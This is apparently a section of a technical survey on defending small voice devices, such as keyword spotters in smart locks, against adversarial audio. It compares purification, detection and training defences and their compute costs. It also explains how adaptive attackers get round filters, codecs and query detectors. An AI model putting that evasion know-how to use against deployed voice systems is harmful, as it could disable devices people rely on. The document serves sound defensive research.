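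An attacker who knows about the defence can calculate one perturbation for all three formats. When Pizarro and colleagues tried this on German speech, the attack produced the chosen sentence every time, at a segment-averaged SNR of 17 to 19 dB. The perturbations were only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than those made for a single format. The researchers also used disagreement between the three formats to detect attacks, but against this attacker the detector did no better than guessing. Adding a second detector, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is, didn't stop the attack either, but the attacker needed louder perturbations, which lowered the SNR to between 10 and −0.5 dB.

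Small devices could use the idea only in a limited form. They could store both 8-bit and 32-bit copies of the NXP keyword spotter, which would take about 140 kilobytes together, but running the 32-bit copy would be harder. Huckelberry and colleagues note that most accelerators for very small devices run only quantised networks, so a 32-bit pass would have to run on the much slower ordinary processor and would need four times the memory for activations. Switching between 8-bit and 16-bit integers would be more practical, as TensorFlow Lite Micro supports both.

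There is also little reason to expect much benefit from random switching. The attacks on speech recognisers aimed to produce an exact sentence with as little noise as possible, so a tiny numerical change could spoil them. An attacker who wants a keyword spotter to miss "stop" can accept any wrong answer and push well past the decision boundary. In the two brain-signal networks, much closer in size to a keyword spotter, perturbations with ε = 0.005 lost at most about 2% of their effect between 32 and 8 bits. If a keyword spotter behaves the same way, random switching would complicate the software and barely weaken the attack.

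## Cleaning the input while the device runs

A device can also slightly alter each incoming sound just before the network classifies it, in the hope of disrupting a finely tuned perturbation while leaving the word intact. Most alterations that take little computation stop only attackers who don't know about them. Two ways of rebuilding speech forced attackers on a transcription system to use much louder perturbations. A diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, protected a classifier of spoken digits better than adversarial training did, but diffusion needs far more computation than a microcontroller can supply.

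### Breaking the perturbation and keeping the sound

The device can apply a transformation g to the input x, computing h(g(x)) instead of h(x), without changing the network h. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019) tested this on five networks that recognise 41 kinds of sound, from fireworks to cello. The perturbations had average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB and came from white-box attacks that did not account for the transformations.

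| Transformation | Clean clips still right | Attacked clips restored | Attacked clips still in the attack's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, SNR 20 dB | 87% | 74% | 3% |
| White noise, SNR 40 dB | 98% | 64% | 32% |
| Echo of a large hall | 83% | 67% | 4% |
| Resampling to 16,000 a second and back | 86% | 48% | 42% |
| Resampling to 8,000 a second and back | 55% | 42% | 28% |
| MP3, 48 kilobits a second | 94% | 50% | 45% |
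| MP3, 128 kilobits a second | 100% | 16% | 84% |

The remaining attacked clips moved to some third class. White noise did best, but the attacks had tried to keep their perturbations as small as possible, and noise at an SNR of 20 dB was at least 30 dB louder than them. The attacker in the smart lock's threat model can also use an SNR of 20 dB, which would make the perturbation as loud as the noise. Random noise that is no louder than a calculated perturbation would hardly disturb it.

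The results also vary between sounds, which the averages don't show. On one network, neither the 20 dB noise nor the echo restored any of the attacked gunshots, though the test had only a few gunshot clips. A successful over-the-air attack has already survived a room's noise and echo, so adding more of both on the device may achieve little.

### What each transformation does, and what it costs

Bit reduction rounds every sample to fewer bits. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) used 6 bits, which leaves 64 levels spaced 1,024 steps apart on the 16-bit scale. A perturbation with ε = 0.01 is less than a third of that spacing, so rounding often removes it, but if it pushes a sample across a rounding boundary, the change grows to 1,024 steps. Rounding also sets most samples of quiet speech to zero.

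Smoothing replaces each sample with the average or the median of itself and its neighbours, which removes abrupt jumps. Resampling lowers the number of samples per second and then fills in the missing ones by interpolation. Hussain and colleagues chose 6,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz, including most of the hiss of the "s" in "stop". MP3 compression reduces the precision of sounds that louder ones mask.

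Linear predictive coding (LPC) is an old method of speech compression that imitates the vocal tract. It describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder e:

x(n) = a₁ · x(n − 1) + … + a₂₀ · x(n − 20) + e(n).

For each 25-millisecond window, the software finds the weights a₁ to a₂₀ that make the remainder as small as possible. It then replaces the remainder with random noise and feeds the noise through the same weights, which produces something like a whispered version of the word. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, which carry the phonetic content.

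The last method in *WaveGuard* reduces the sound to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilds a waveform from it. It estimates the strength of each frequency from the bands, then estimates the missing phase with Griffin-Lim or a similar procedure. A log-mel keyword spotter discards the phase anyway, so any protection would come from detail lost within the bands and from errors in the rebuilt waveform.

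The operation counts below are rough and cover one second of sound, or 16,000 samples. For comparison, the smaller keyword spotter in *VIC-KD* uses 1.6 million multiplications to make an entire decision.

| Method | Assumed setting | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bit reduction | 6 bits | 16,000 roundings |
| Median smoothing | Middle value of 3 samples | 48,000 comparisons |
| Resampling | 6,000 a second and back, 64 weights per sample | 1.4 million multiplications |
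| LPC | 20 weights, new window every 12.5 ms | 1.3 million |
| MP3 | Encoding and decoding | A few million |
| Mel rebuilding | 30 rounds of Griffin-Lim | 40 million |
| Neural codec | EnCodec, encoding and decoding | 3 billion |
| Diffusion | Three steps of DiffWave | 900 billion |

Real software can be much slower than such counts suggest. When Hussain and colleagues timed these methods on a server processor, bit reduction took 1 millisecond per recording, resampling took 148 and mel rebuilding took 569. LPC was the slowest at 781 milliseconds, although a well-written version should need much less computation than mel rebuilding.

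### When the attacker knows about the transformation

All these methods face the same objection. An adaptive attacker puts the transformation into the calculation and looks for a perturbation that survives it:

maximise the average, over the defence's random choices, of ℓ(h(g(x + δ)), y).

An attacker can backpropagate through filters and resampling, just as through the front end. The attacker can handle rounding with the straight-through estimator, and random noise by averaging the gradient over several draws.

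Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, ran such attacks on a large classifier of the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. They tested five defences: average smoothing, median smoothing, downsampling, a low-pass filter and a band-pass filter. Under 100 steps of PGD with ε = 0.002, accuracy fell to 1% with each defence, the same as with none. Under a grey-box attack that estimated gradients from the scores, accuracy was between 16% and 24% with the defences and 21% without them.

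A designer should therefore not rely on any of these filters alone. Eisenhofer and colleagues' removal of inaudible sound did much better against attackers who knew about it, but they had retrained the recogniser on the filtered sound. The network in this test had not been trained on the output of any of the five filters.

### Comparing the answers before and after

Transformations can also be used to detect attacks. A small change to the audio often alters the transcript of an attacked recording but usually leaves the transcript of ordinary speech nearly the same. *WaveGuard* transcribes both the recording x and its transformed version g(x), then counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. It flags the recording if that count, divided by the length of the longer transcript, exceeds a threshold.

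Hussain and colleagues tested this on two speech transcription models with 100 recordings. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, it classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly when the attack aimed to produce a chosen phrase, including an attack designed to keep working in simulated rooms. Its accuracy fell to 83% to 92% on universal perturbations that only garbled the speech, which are the closest match to the attack on the lock.

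They then attacked the detector itself. The adaptive attack had to make the transcripts from before and after the transformation both match the attacker's phrase. At first it could change each sample by up to 500 steps on the 16-bit scale (ε = 0.015), and it lowered that limit each time it succeeded. If the detector withstood this attack, they raised the starting limit to 1,000 and then 4,000. The last column of the table gives the average perturbation size at which the detector's accuracy had fallen to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

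| Transformation | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker, limit 500 | Perturbation that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 92 steps |
| Bit reduction | 98.5% | 50% | 215 steps |
| Resampling | 100% | 50% | 342 steps |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | 2,167 steps |
| Mel rebuilding | 100% | 95.5% | 2,461 steps |

With no detector, fooling the recogniser took a perturbation of 81 steps on average. LPC and mel rebuilding forced the attacker to make it about 27 and 30 times as loud, an increase of nearly 30 dB, which anyone in the room would hear. Attacks using the straight-through estimator had failed against both defences, so Hussain and colleagues wrote versions of the defences that let real gradients through. Testing with the estimator alone would have made both seem stronger than they were. Even so, these are the best results for any transformation that a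 small computer could plausibly run.

### Why a keyword gives a detector less to compare

Much of the attacker's difficulty in that test came from the length of the transcript. To pass as "hey google cancel my medical appointment", a perturbation has to produce about forty correct characters both before and after the transformation, and each character also depends on its neighbours. Hussain and colleagues point out that attacking an image classifier is easier, because both versions need only get the same single label. A keyword spotter also assigns a single label, so if both versions of "stop" come out as "go", the outputs match and the detector misses the attack.

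Comparing keywords is also coarser than comparing transcripts. Two transcripts can differ by 5% or by 60%, so the designer can set a threshold between ordinary slips and attacks, whereas two keywords either match or don't. An ordinary "off" spoken near a running tap might become "up" after the transformation and count as an attack. Comparing class probabilities makes the test somewhat finer, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.50 for "go" is suspicious even if "go" remains the top answer. But the attacker can also add that difference to the loss used to craft the attack.

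An attacker who only wants to block a command can also evade this check more easily. The classifier may label a perturbed "lock" as "unknown word" both before and after the transformation, so the labels match and the check does not flag the input.

A device can run the check continuously or only when the network detects a keyword. If it compared answers twice a second and wrongly flagged 1% of the comparisons, it would raise about 1,700 false flags a day. Checking only after a detection avoids nearly all of these and saves most of the computation, but it can catch only false commands, because if an attack hides the word "lock", the network detects no keyword and the check never runs.

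Even a correct flag may not help, because a lock that ignores a suspicious "lock" command leaves the door open to the attacker.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, propose recovering the classifier's original answer for a flagged input. Their program attacks the input again, lowering the probability of its current class until the answer changes. Many attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so a small change often returns the input to the right class. On three image datasets, this recovered the answer for more than 90% of inputs after each of seven untargeted attacks.

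The method worked much less well when the attack had pushed the input further. Against a targeted FGSM attack aimed at the network's fifth most probable class, it restored only 12% to 17%. An attacker who knows about the method can deliberately push the input well past the decision boundary. The method also requires the device to compute gradients, which microcontroller software for running trained networks usually can't do.

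### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound with trained networks. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook, a stored table of typical patterns, then uses a second codebook to approximate whatever the first one missed, and so on. A decoder turns the sum of the chosen entries back into sound. A few codebooks preserve only the broad character of the sound, and adding more restores the fine detail, possibly including the perturbation.

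Sadasivan and colleagues tested one such codec, EnCodec, against their attack on Qwen2-Audio. The attack sound made the model respond as if it had heard the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". When EnCodec processed a phone's recording of that sound, the attack never worked at any of five compression levels. When EnCodec processed the original file instead, the attack worked half the time at the lightest compression and never at the other four.

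Much simpler changes also stopped the recorded version, which had still worked after passing through a real room. Raising or lowering the sample rate by a fifth was enough, and so was a noise filter at full strength, though not at 75%. An attack prepared for rooms can therefore fail against a change its maker didn't foresee. Sadasivan and colleagues didn't account for any of these defences when making the attack, but they expect that an attacker who did would get past them. The test sounds contained no user's voice, so the results don't show how well speech survives the same treatment.

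Prescott and colleagues ran the missing adaptive test on speech transcription. The table shows the share of words that Whisper, a widely used transcription model, got wrong. The attacker ignored the codec in the first column, and in the second used the straight-through estimator to get past it, with a budget five times as large.

| Defence | Unaware attack, ε = 0.001 | Straight-through attack, ε = 0.005 |
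|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | – |
| MP3 | 20% | 59% |
| Opus (an ordinary codec for calls) | 19% | 22% |
| EnCodec | 11% | 7% |
| DAC (neural codec) | 11% | 7% |
| Mimi (neural codec) | 9% | 7% |

The last three rows are suspicious because an attacker who knows about the defence and is allowed to be five times as loud should do more damage, but here did less. The estimator is unreliable for a system that jumps between codebook entries.

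Prescott and colleagues therefore built an attack that follows those jumps. While computing gradients, it replaces the nearest codebook entry with a blend of all entries. Entry j, at distance dⱼ from the encoder's output, gets a weight proportional to

exp(−dⱼ² ÷ τ).

With a large τ (tau), many entries contribute and the gradient is smooth. The attack gradually lowers τ so that the blend approaches the single nearest entry, then tests the finished perturbation on the real codec. This attack generally caused the most errors of the three. An intermediate number of codebooks often looked best under the unaware attack, but that advantage largely disappeared under this one. The attack used the same τ schedule for every codec, so an attacker who tuned the schedule for each one might cause more errors.

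The ordinary codecs did badly even against an unaware attacker when the recogniser was wav2vec 2.0. The recogniser got 10% of words wrong with the perturbation alone and 18% after MP3 compression, which did more harm than the attack at such low bit rates.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models generate sound or images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. A network learns to do this by seeing clean examples with known amounts of noise added. Wu and colleagues use one as a cleaner in a system they call AudioPure. It first adds noise to the incoming sound:

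noisy sound = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is random noise with a level of 1 and a is slightly below 1. The noise swamps the perturbation. The diffusion model then estimates the noise and takes it out in a few steps, and the classifier receives the result. The model learned from clean speech, so what it restores should resemble speech and not the perturbation.

AudioPure uses DiffWave, a diffusion model that works directly on sound samples, and runs three of its 200 steps. With DiffWave's standard settings, this gives a = 0.9994, so the added noise has a level of √(1 − 0.9994), or about 0.024. Loud speech with a level of 0.1 would have an SNR of 12 dB. For quiet speech with a level of 0.01, the noise is 8 dB louder than the speech, so a device would need gain control first.

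The next table shows how the best number of steps depends on the budget. It gives accuracy under ten steps of PGD with gradients computed through the whole defence.

| Steps (noise level) | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.008 | ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 (0.010) | 94% | 76% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 (0.017) | 90% | 89% | 70% | 21% |
| 3 (0.024) | 89% | 86% | 85% | 53% |
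| 5 (0.039) | 84% | 83% | 84% | 69% |
| 10 (0.074) | 67% | 66% | 68% | 63% |

In each column, the best setting added noise two to five times as large as ε. The perturbation still worked with less noise, but too much made the word unrecognizable. The designer has to fix the number of steps before the attacker chooses ε. Five steps would be sensible for the lock, because its attacker can use ε = 0.01 against loud speech.

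Ten PGD steps are a fairly weak attack. Against 100 steps at ε = 0.002, the three-step version of AudioPure kept 84% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 71%. On clean audio, they scored 97% and 100% respectively. AudioPure also kept 84% when the attack limited the perturbation's total energy instead of its largest sample. The other network had not been trained on this kind of attack, and its accuracy fell to 65%. Against the grey-box attack, the adversarially trained network did better, with 92% accuracy to AudioPure's 86%.

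Averaging the gradient over more random draws barely helped the attacker. But to save memory, Wu and colleagues computed gradients by running the diffusion equations backwards instead of storing every intermediate result, which can introduce errors. Because there are only three steps, a tester with a large graphics card could store all the intermediate results and check this finding with exact gradients.

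A diffusion model can also clean the mel spectrogram as if it were a picture. This needs less computation but protected less well, with 71% accuracy under the same 100-step attack and 49% under the version of that attack that limits energy.

The undefended classifier scored 100% on digits, but real keywords may be harder. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four keywords from a collection by the chip maker Qualcomm, with clips between about half a second and two seconds long. After they fine-tuned DiffWave on those keywords, clean accuracy fell from 100% to 91%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 61%. The test used only 100 clips, but a nine-point loss on ordinary speech is too large for most products. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the small networks in *VIC-KD* by less than two points.

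### Cleaning only suspicious sounds

Cleaning does the most harm to sounds that don't need it, so newer work varies the strength of the cleaning. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes *sample-specific noise injection*, which uses a diffusion model to choose the amount of noise for each recording.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use cleaning both to detect attacks and to remove them. Their classifiers decide whether speech is real or computer-generated, and the attacker wants a fake to pass as real. The system cleans each recording lightly and measures how far the classifier's "real" score falls. If the score falls unusually far compared with ordinary recordings, the system returns to the original and cleans it much more strongly.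 Otherwise it classifies the original unchanged.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the classifier accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech. A PGD attack with ε = 0.005 raised this rate from 1.2% to 61.9% for one classifier, AASIST. Cleaning every recording at one fixed strength lowered it to 9.2%, and cleaning only the flagged recordings lowered it to 4.3%. On unattacked recordings, the fixed method raised the rate to 4.1% and the selective method raised it to 1.8%.

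An attacker who knew about the check could keep the score from falling far enough to trigger it. On both classifiers in this test, the system then flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, down from over 90%. The equal error rate for AASIST rose to 25%, still well below the 64% with no defence. But plain bit reduction did better, at 17%, and used almost no computation.

A stronger attack would probably do more damage than these adaptive figures show. The attack used only 20 steps and relied on the straight-through estimator, which had made neural codecs look more robust than they were. Kayhan and Yan warn that more steps or more random draws could lower the protection further.

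The light cleaning took 6 to 9 seconds per recording on a workstation graphics card, and the strong cleaning took another 24 to 45. Even with that card, a glass-break alarm would be too slow, because an intruder could enter before it classified the first sound.

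## Fitting a defence into the device's memory and time

A keyword spotter that listens continuously must process each second of sound within a second, and it has to share a small memory with everything else on the chip. In *SpotOn*, Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen (2024) designed a defended keyword spotter around those limits and timed it on real hardware. It runs fast enough on a Raspberry Pi 4 but not on a small microcontroller, and its best robustness figures come from attacks that did not take its main filter into account. Most small devices would do better with adversarial training, which adds no computation on the chip, and a few safeguards outside the classifier.

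### Eight networks and two attacks

Jabbeen and colleagues first looked for a network that resists attacks by itself. They trained eight networks on ten Speech Commands words and attacked each network in two ways. The genetic attack tried to turn each of 500 clips into each of the nine other words, for a total of 4,500 attempts per network. The second, called the real-time attack here, is much closer to what an attacker needs against live speech. It takes the beginning of a word as input and predicts what noise to add to the rest. They trained it to cause any wrong answer, using 30,000 clips and the network's class probabilities.

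| Network | Size | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | Real-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 314 KB | 88% | 1% | 65% |
| Depthwise separable convolutional | 118 KB | 96% | 7% | 55% |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 317 KB | 97% | 9% | 49% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 322 KB | 82% | 9% | 34% |
| Convolutional | 3.8 MB | 95% | 11% | 61% |
| Recurrent (basic LSTM) | 257 KB | 96% | 17% | 57% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 314 KB | 97% | 17% | 60% |
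| Transformer | 28 MB | 95% | 58% | 90% |

A transformer works out how much weight to give every other part of the clip when processing each part. Jabbeen and colleagues credit these attention weights for the result and show that the weights hardly changed when either attack altered a recording of "stop", but a single clip can only illustrate that explanation. The transformer is also by far the largest network in the table, but size probably isn't the whole reason, because a compact version that takes up less space than the convolutional network still scored 51% under the genetic attack.

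The transformer's advantage disappeared when the attacker knew its weights. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on 900 clips cut its accuracy to 10%. The 58% therefore reflects the limits of a genetic search more than the robustness of the network. Jabbeen and colleagues assumed the other seven networks would do worse, so they did not run the white-box attack on them.

They also tried averaging the probabilities of those seven networks. When they ran the genetic attack against the average, as an informed attacker would, accuracy was 13%.

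### What the filter's figures mean

Since the transformer alone wasn't enough, SpotOn puts a mel filter in front of it. The filter rebuilds each clip from its mel spectrogram before the device computes the MFCCs.

| Attack | Full transformer | With mel filter | Compact transformer | With mel filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 58% | 82% | 51% | 74% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10% | 91% | 8% | 87% |
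| Real-time | 99% | 79% | 95% | 73% |

The 99% in the last row doesn't match the 90% in the comparison of eight networks, and is higher than the transformer's accuracy on clean clips. The two tests probably counted clips differently, so only comparisons within that row are of much use.

Jabbeen and colleagues made the attacked recordings against the network alone and then passed them through the filter. They rebuilt the attack for the averaged networks, but they report no attack rebuilt to pass through the filter. The 82% and 91% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know the filter is there, though anyone who takes a purchased device apart can find it.

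An experiment by Hussain and colleagues on a speech transcription model suggests how much an informed attacker might gain. They computed attacks through mel rebuilding. With changes of up to 500 steps per sample, the model never transcribed the rebuilt sound as the attacker's exact phrase. With changes of up to 4,000 steps, it did so in 31% of attempts. These results are encouraging for SpotOn, but SpotOn's attacker has an easier task, needing only one wrong word, and only from the rebuilt sound.

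The other experiment is closer to keyword spotting, and its results are much less encouraging. Wu and colleagues put a trained noise remover, Conv-TasNet, in front of their classifier of spoken digits. Accuracy was 98% on clean audio, but PGD computed through both networks at ε = 0.002 cut accuracy to 13% after 10 steps and 1% after 70. Training the noise remover further on attacks against the whole system raised those figures to 52% and 41% but lowered clean accuracy to 90%.

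SpotOn's robust accuracy against an informed attacker could be anywhere below the published figures. Hussain and colleagues have already written a version of mel rebuilding that passes gradients, so testing SpotOn against such an attacker should be fairly easy. Designers shouldn't rely on the filter until someone has run that test.

Under the real-time attack, the filter made the transformer about 20 points less accurate. The filter blurs the word slightly when it rebuilds the audio, and the added noise may then be enough to change the transformer's answer. For a lock that has to recognise its owner's spoken "lock", this row matters more than the other two.

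### Catching repeated queries

A genetic attack has to try many slightly different versions of one clip, and SpotOn tries to detect these near-copies while the attack is running. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the idea for images. SpotOn applies it to sound using Olaf (Six, 2023), a program for recognising recordings. Olaf finds peaks in the spectrogram, groups them in twos or threes, and stores each group as a fingerprint. Two versions of one recording share many fingerprints, while two separate utterances of "stop" should share few or none, because their peaks fall at different times and frequencies.

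If at least a tenth of a clip's fingerprints match stored ones, SpotOn withholds its answer, so the attacker learns nothing from the query. Jabbeen and colleagues tested this check against the genetic attack, using ten clips of each word. Without the check, the attack succeeded 87% of the time and needed 240 queries on average. With it, the device detected 99% of attacks, after five queries on average. An 87% success rate is impossible against a transformer that still gets 58% of attacked clips right, so this test presumably used a weaker network.

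The check doesn't stop an attacker who has read the weights out of the chip and runs the attack on their own computer. Jabbeen and colleagues suggest keeping the model in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that other software can't read, but many cheap microcontrollers have no room for one. The check would probably also miss the copying attack from the compression experiments, because all 50,000 of its queries can be different recordings.

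An attacker who does send similar queries can still avoid detection. Attackers on image services can spread their queries over several accounts or add random changes to make them look less alike (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). Similarly, someone attacking a voice device can buy a second one, or restart the first if it keeps its query fingerprints only in working memory.

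A stricter check catches more of these queries but also blocks more innocent ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show this with a simple detector that rounds each feature to a whole number and flags a query if the result equals that of an earlier one. For such a detector,

detection rate ≤ 1 − p · (1 − false-alarm rate),

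where p is the chance that the attacker's random change moves a query from the middle of one step to another step. Take a single feature and changes with a standard deviation of half a step. Then p is 32%, and a detector with 1% false alarms can catch at most 69% of the queries. If the attacker doubles the changes, p rises to 62% and the limit falls to 39%. Larger changes also give the attacker a rougher estimate of the slope, so evasion isn't free.

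Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by also checking the class probabilities. An attacker chooses each query in response to the previous answer, so the probabilities depend on one another in a way that those of ordinary similar pictures don't. On images, their detector caught all the attacks with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for other recent detectors. A voice device could record its probabilities using almost no extra memory or time, but nobody has tried this on keywords.

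Jabbeen and colleagues report that legitimate clips had distinct fingerprints but give no false-alarm rate for a home. A beeping washing machine or a repeated jingle might well match its own earlier fingerprints. The looped perturbation in the lock's threat model might too, because it sends the same peaks into the microphone every second. SpotOn would then withhold its answer when the owner says "lock", as the attacker intended. A safer defence would respond more slowly after dozens of close matches and never block a command that protects the owner.

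### A secret order for the features

Jabbeen and colleagues also looked for a defence that adds almost no computation at run time. Each device gets a secret key that sets an order for the 40 MFCCs. The device shuffles every window into that order, and the manufacturer trains the device's network on features shuffled the same way. The MFCCs can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, so an attacker can't guess the key. The researchers hope that a perturbation made on one device will fail on another.

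Under the genetic attack, networks classified 85% to 94% of clips correctly when the perturbations were made for a network with another key, and 55% to 76% when they were made for the network itself. The key may not explain this difference, because genetic perturbations hardly transfer between networks anyway. The ordinary transformer, which has no key, kept 87% to 94% accuracy against perturbations made for the seven other kinds of network. Training the same network twice without a key, then measuring transfer between the two copies, would show whether the key matters, but this test is missing.

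The Carlini-Wagner attack did transfer to networks with different keys, where accuracy stayed between 15% and 31%, hardly better than on the network under attack. This isn't surprising, because a transformer of this kind starts by computing weighted sums of each window's values, and a sum doesn't depend on order. If one network computes 2a + 5b and another receives b before a, training can give the second the weights 5 and 2. The two networks then respond to the sound, and so to the perturbation, in the same way.

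Defences that transform images with a secret key have their own weaknesses. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) assumes that the attacker can't get the key, but a lock would store the key in the same chip as the weights, so an attacker who extracted one could get the other. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that attacks using only queries don't need the key. Training a network for each key takes 26 minutes, so giving a million locks their own keys would take about 49 years of computer time.

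### One second of sound in 800 milliseconds

The original transformer takes 584 milliseconds per decision on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Jabbeen and colleagues found that the three attention heads in its first layer, which weigh the clip in parallel, produced nearly identical patterns, so they used fewer heads. They then merged successive operations, pruned small weights, quantised the remaining weights to 8 bits and used routines written for the processor. These changes cut the model from 28 MB to 3.3 MB and the time per decision to 115 milliseconds.

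| Part of SpotOn | Time for one second of sound |
|---|---|
| Mel filter | 423 ms |
| Compact transformer | 115 ms |
| Fingerprint check | 550 ms |
| Everything, measured together | 800 ms |

Running the three parts one after another would take 1,088 milliseconds, and the device would fall behind. SpotOn runs the fingerprint check on a separate core, alongside the other two parts. Ideally this would take about 550 milliseconds in total, but it takes 800, so the parts evidently slow each other down or need extra work to coordinate. With a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, that still leaves a comfortable margin.

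SpotOn has no time to process overlapping stretches of sound, though. It fills one buffer with a second of sound while it processes another, so a word that starts near the end of one buffer gets cut in two. Ordinary keyword spotters avoid this by classifying overlapping stretches several times a second, but two full passes of SpotOn per second of sound would take 1.6 seconds. The transformer alone could make four passes in 460 milliseconds, so the device might run it often and use the filter and the fingerprint check only on sounds that resemble a command.

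### Six buffers on a smaller chip

The second device in the study, the Sensortile, is closer to the hardware in a watch or a cheap lock. It has one core at 80 MHz, 1 MB of storage and 128 KB of working memory. The compact transformer uses 500 KB of the storage and needs 5.2 seconds to process each second of sound.

Jabbeen and colleagues propose six one-second buffers to hold new sound in the meantime. This works for a single word followed by quiet, but the answer comes five seconds late, which is too late for an urgent command such as telling a robot to stop. If the sound continues, the backlog grows by about 0.8 seconds every second. The next table shows how much the device would have to store if it discarded nothing, at 32 KB per second of sound.

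| Continuous sound so far | Clips finished | Clips in memory | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 0 | 6 | 192 KB |
| 10 s | 1 | 9 | 288 KB |
| 30 s | 5 | 25 | 800 KB |
| 60 s | 11 | 49 | 1,568 KB |

Six buffers fill in six seconds, and the device then needs another 26 seconds of quiet to catch up, so a television in the room would defeat this approach. The buffers also take 192 KB, which is more than the Sensortile's whole working memory. Storing each sample in 8 bits would halve that to 96 KB and leave 32 KB for the network's activations and everything else.

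These times cover only the network, because Jabbeen and colleagues didn't time the mel filter or the fingerprint check on the Sensortile. The transformer runs 45 times slower there than on the Raspberry Pi, and if the filter slowed by the same factor, it would take about 19 seconds. The fingerprint check can't run on the Sensortile because it uses Olaf, which according to Six needs at least 250 KB of memory, more than the Sensortile has.

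An ordinary keyword spotter runs much faster on this kind of processor. Official benchmark results listed by Plumerai (2022), a company that sells software for small chips, range from 72 to 144 milliseconds per decision on the same type of core at 120 MHz. At 80 MHz that would be roughly 110 to 220 milliseconds, so the compact transformer takes 24 to 48 times as long.

### Drawing up a budget for another device

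The NXP keyword spotter is a good example for a budget because Jakuš and Džapo timed both its front end and its network. Computing the MFCCs takes 0.43 milliseconds per window, or 42 milliseconds for the 98 windows in a second of sound. The table assumes four decisions a second.

| Work per second of sound | With the accelerator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 42 ms | 42 ms |
| Four runs of the network | 15 ms | 913 ms |
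| Total | 57 ms | 955 ms |

A designer who measured only the network would misjudge the time left for a defence, whether or not the chip uses the accelerator. With the accelerator, the front end takes longer than the network, and the chip is idle 94% of the time. Without it, no time is left for any defence that runs on the device.

A defence can run slowly even when the accelerator is idle. The slow part of mel rebuilding is Griffin-Lim, and the ordinary processor would probably have to do most of this work. Thirty rounds need nearly 6,000 Fourier transforms per second of sound. If each transform took as long as computing one window of MFCCs, that would add 2.5 seconds for each second of sound. The real delay should be shorter, because computing MFCCs involves more than a Fourier transform.

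Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, found a similar problem when they measured whole keyword spotters on three microcontrollers. On the one with an accelerator, some layers of a network called TENet had filters too large for the accelerator, so the processor had to run them and data had to move back and forth between the two. A defence that adds an unusual layer could cause the same problem, so it needs testing on the actual chip. The smallest network they tested has 4,600 parameters and scored 88.8% on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A version with 14,400 parameters reached 92.4%.

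When the systems are ranked by latency multiplied by energy, two of the chips come out about equal, although one is faster and the other uses less energy. The chip that uses less energy is the better choice for a battery-powered lock, so the lock's designer should compare latency and energy separately.

A defence shortens battery life if it keeps the chip busy for longer. MLCommons says chips of this class can run a network on less than 50 milliwatts. Four AA batteries hold roughly 12 watt-hours, enough for ten days at a constant 50 milliwatts. If the chip were busy 6% of the time, they would last over five months, ignoring the power it and the microphone use while idle. If a defence kept the chip busy 80% of the time, as SpotOn does on the Raspberry Pi, they would last less than two weeks.

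Newer chips leave more room for a defence. Syntiant (2025) says its NDP120 chip is busy only about 2% of the time in the benchmark's continuous wake-word test. STMicroelectronics reports 48 keyword decisions a second on a 2025 microcontroller, using just over a sixth of the energy of one of its older models. These figures come from the manufacturers, and the benchmark doesn't include attacks, so they show how much time a defence could use but not whether it would work. Some defences are still too slow for these chips. In tests by Wu and colleagues, AudioPure with three diffusion steps took 1.02 seconds to process a one-second clip on a desktop graphics card.

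After taking the measurements, the designer can decide what runs all the time. Training defences come first because they don't increase the network's running time. The results in *VIC-KD* suggest that adversarial training works even on small keyword spotters, at least against quiet attacks. Jabbeen and colleagues dismiss adversarial training, saying it needs examples of every attack, but they report no test of it.

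Training can also penalise a network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input, which takes less computation than adversarial training. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines such a penalty with quantisation-aware training for very small networks. On the digit classifier, Wu and colleagues' best setting reached only 18% accuracy under 70 steps of PGD, so adversarial training still looks better.

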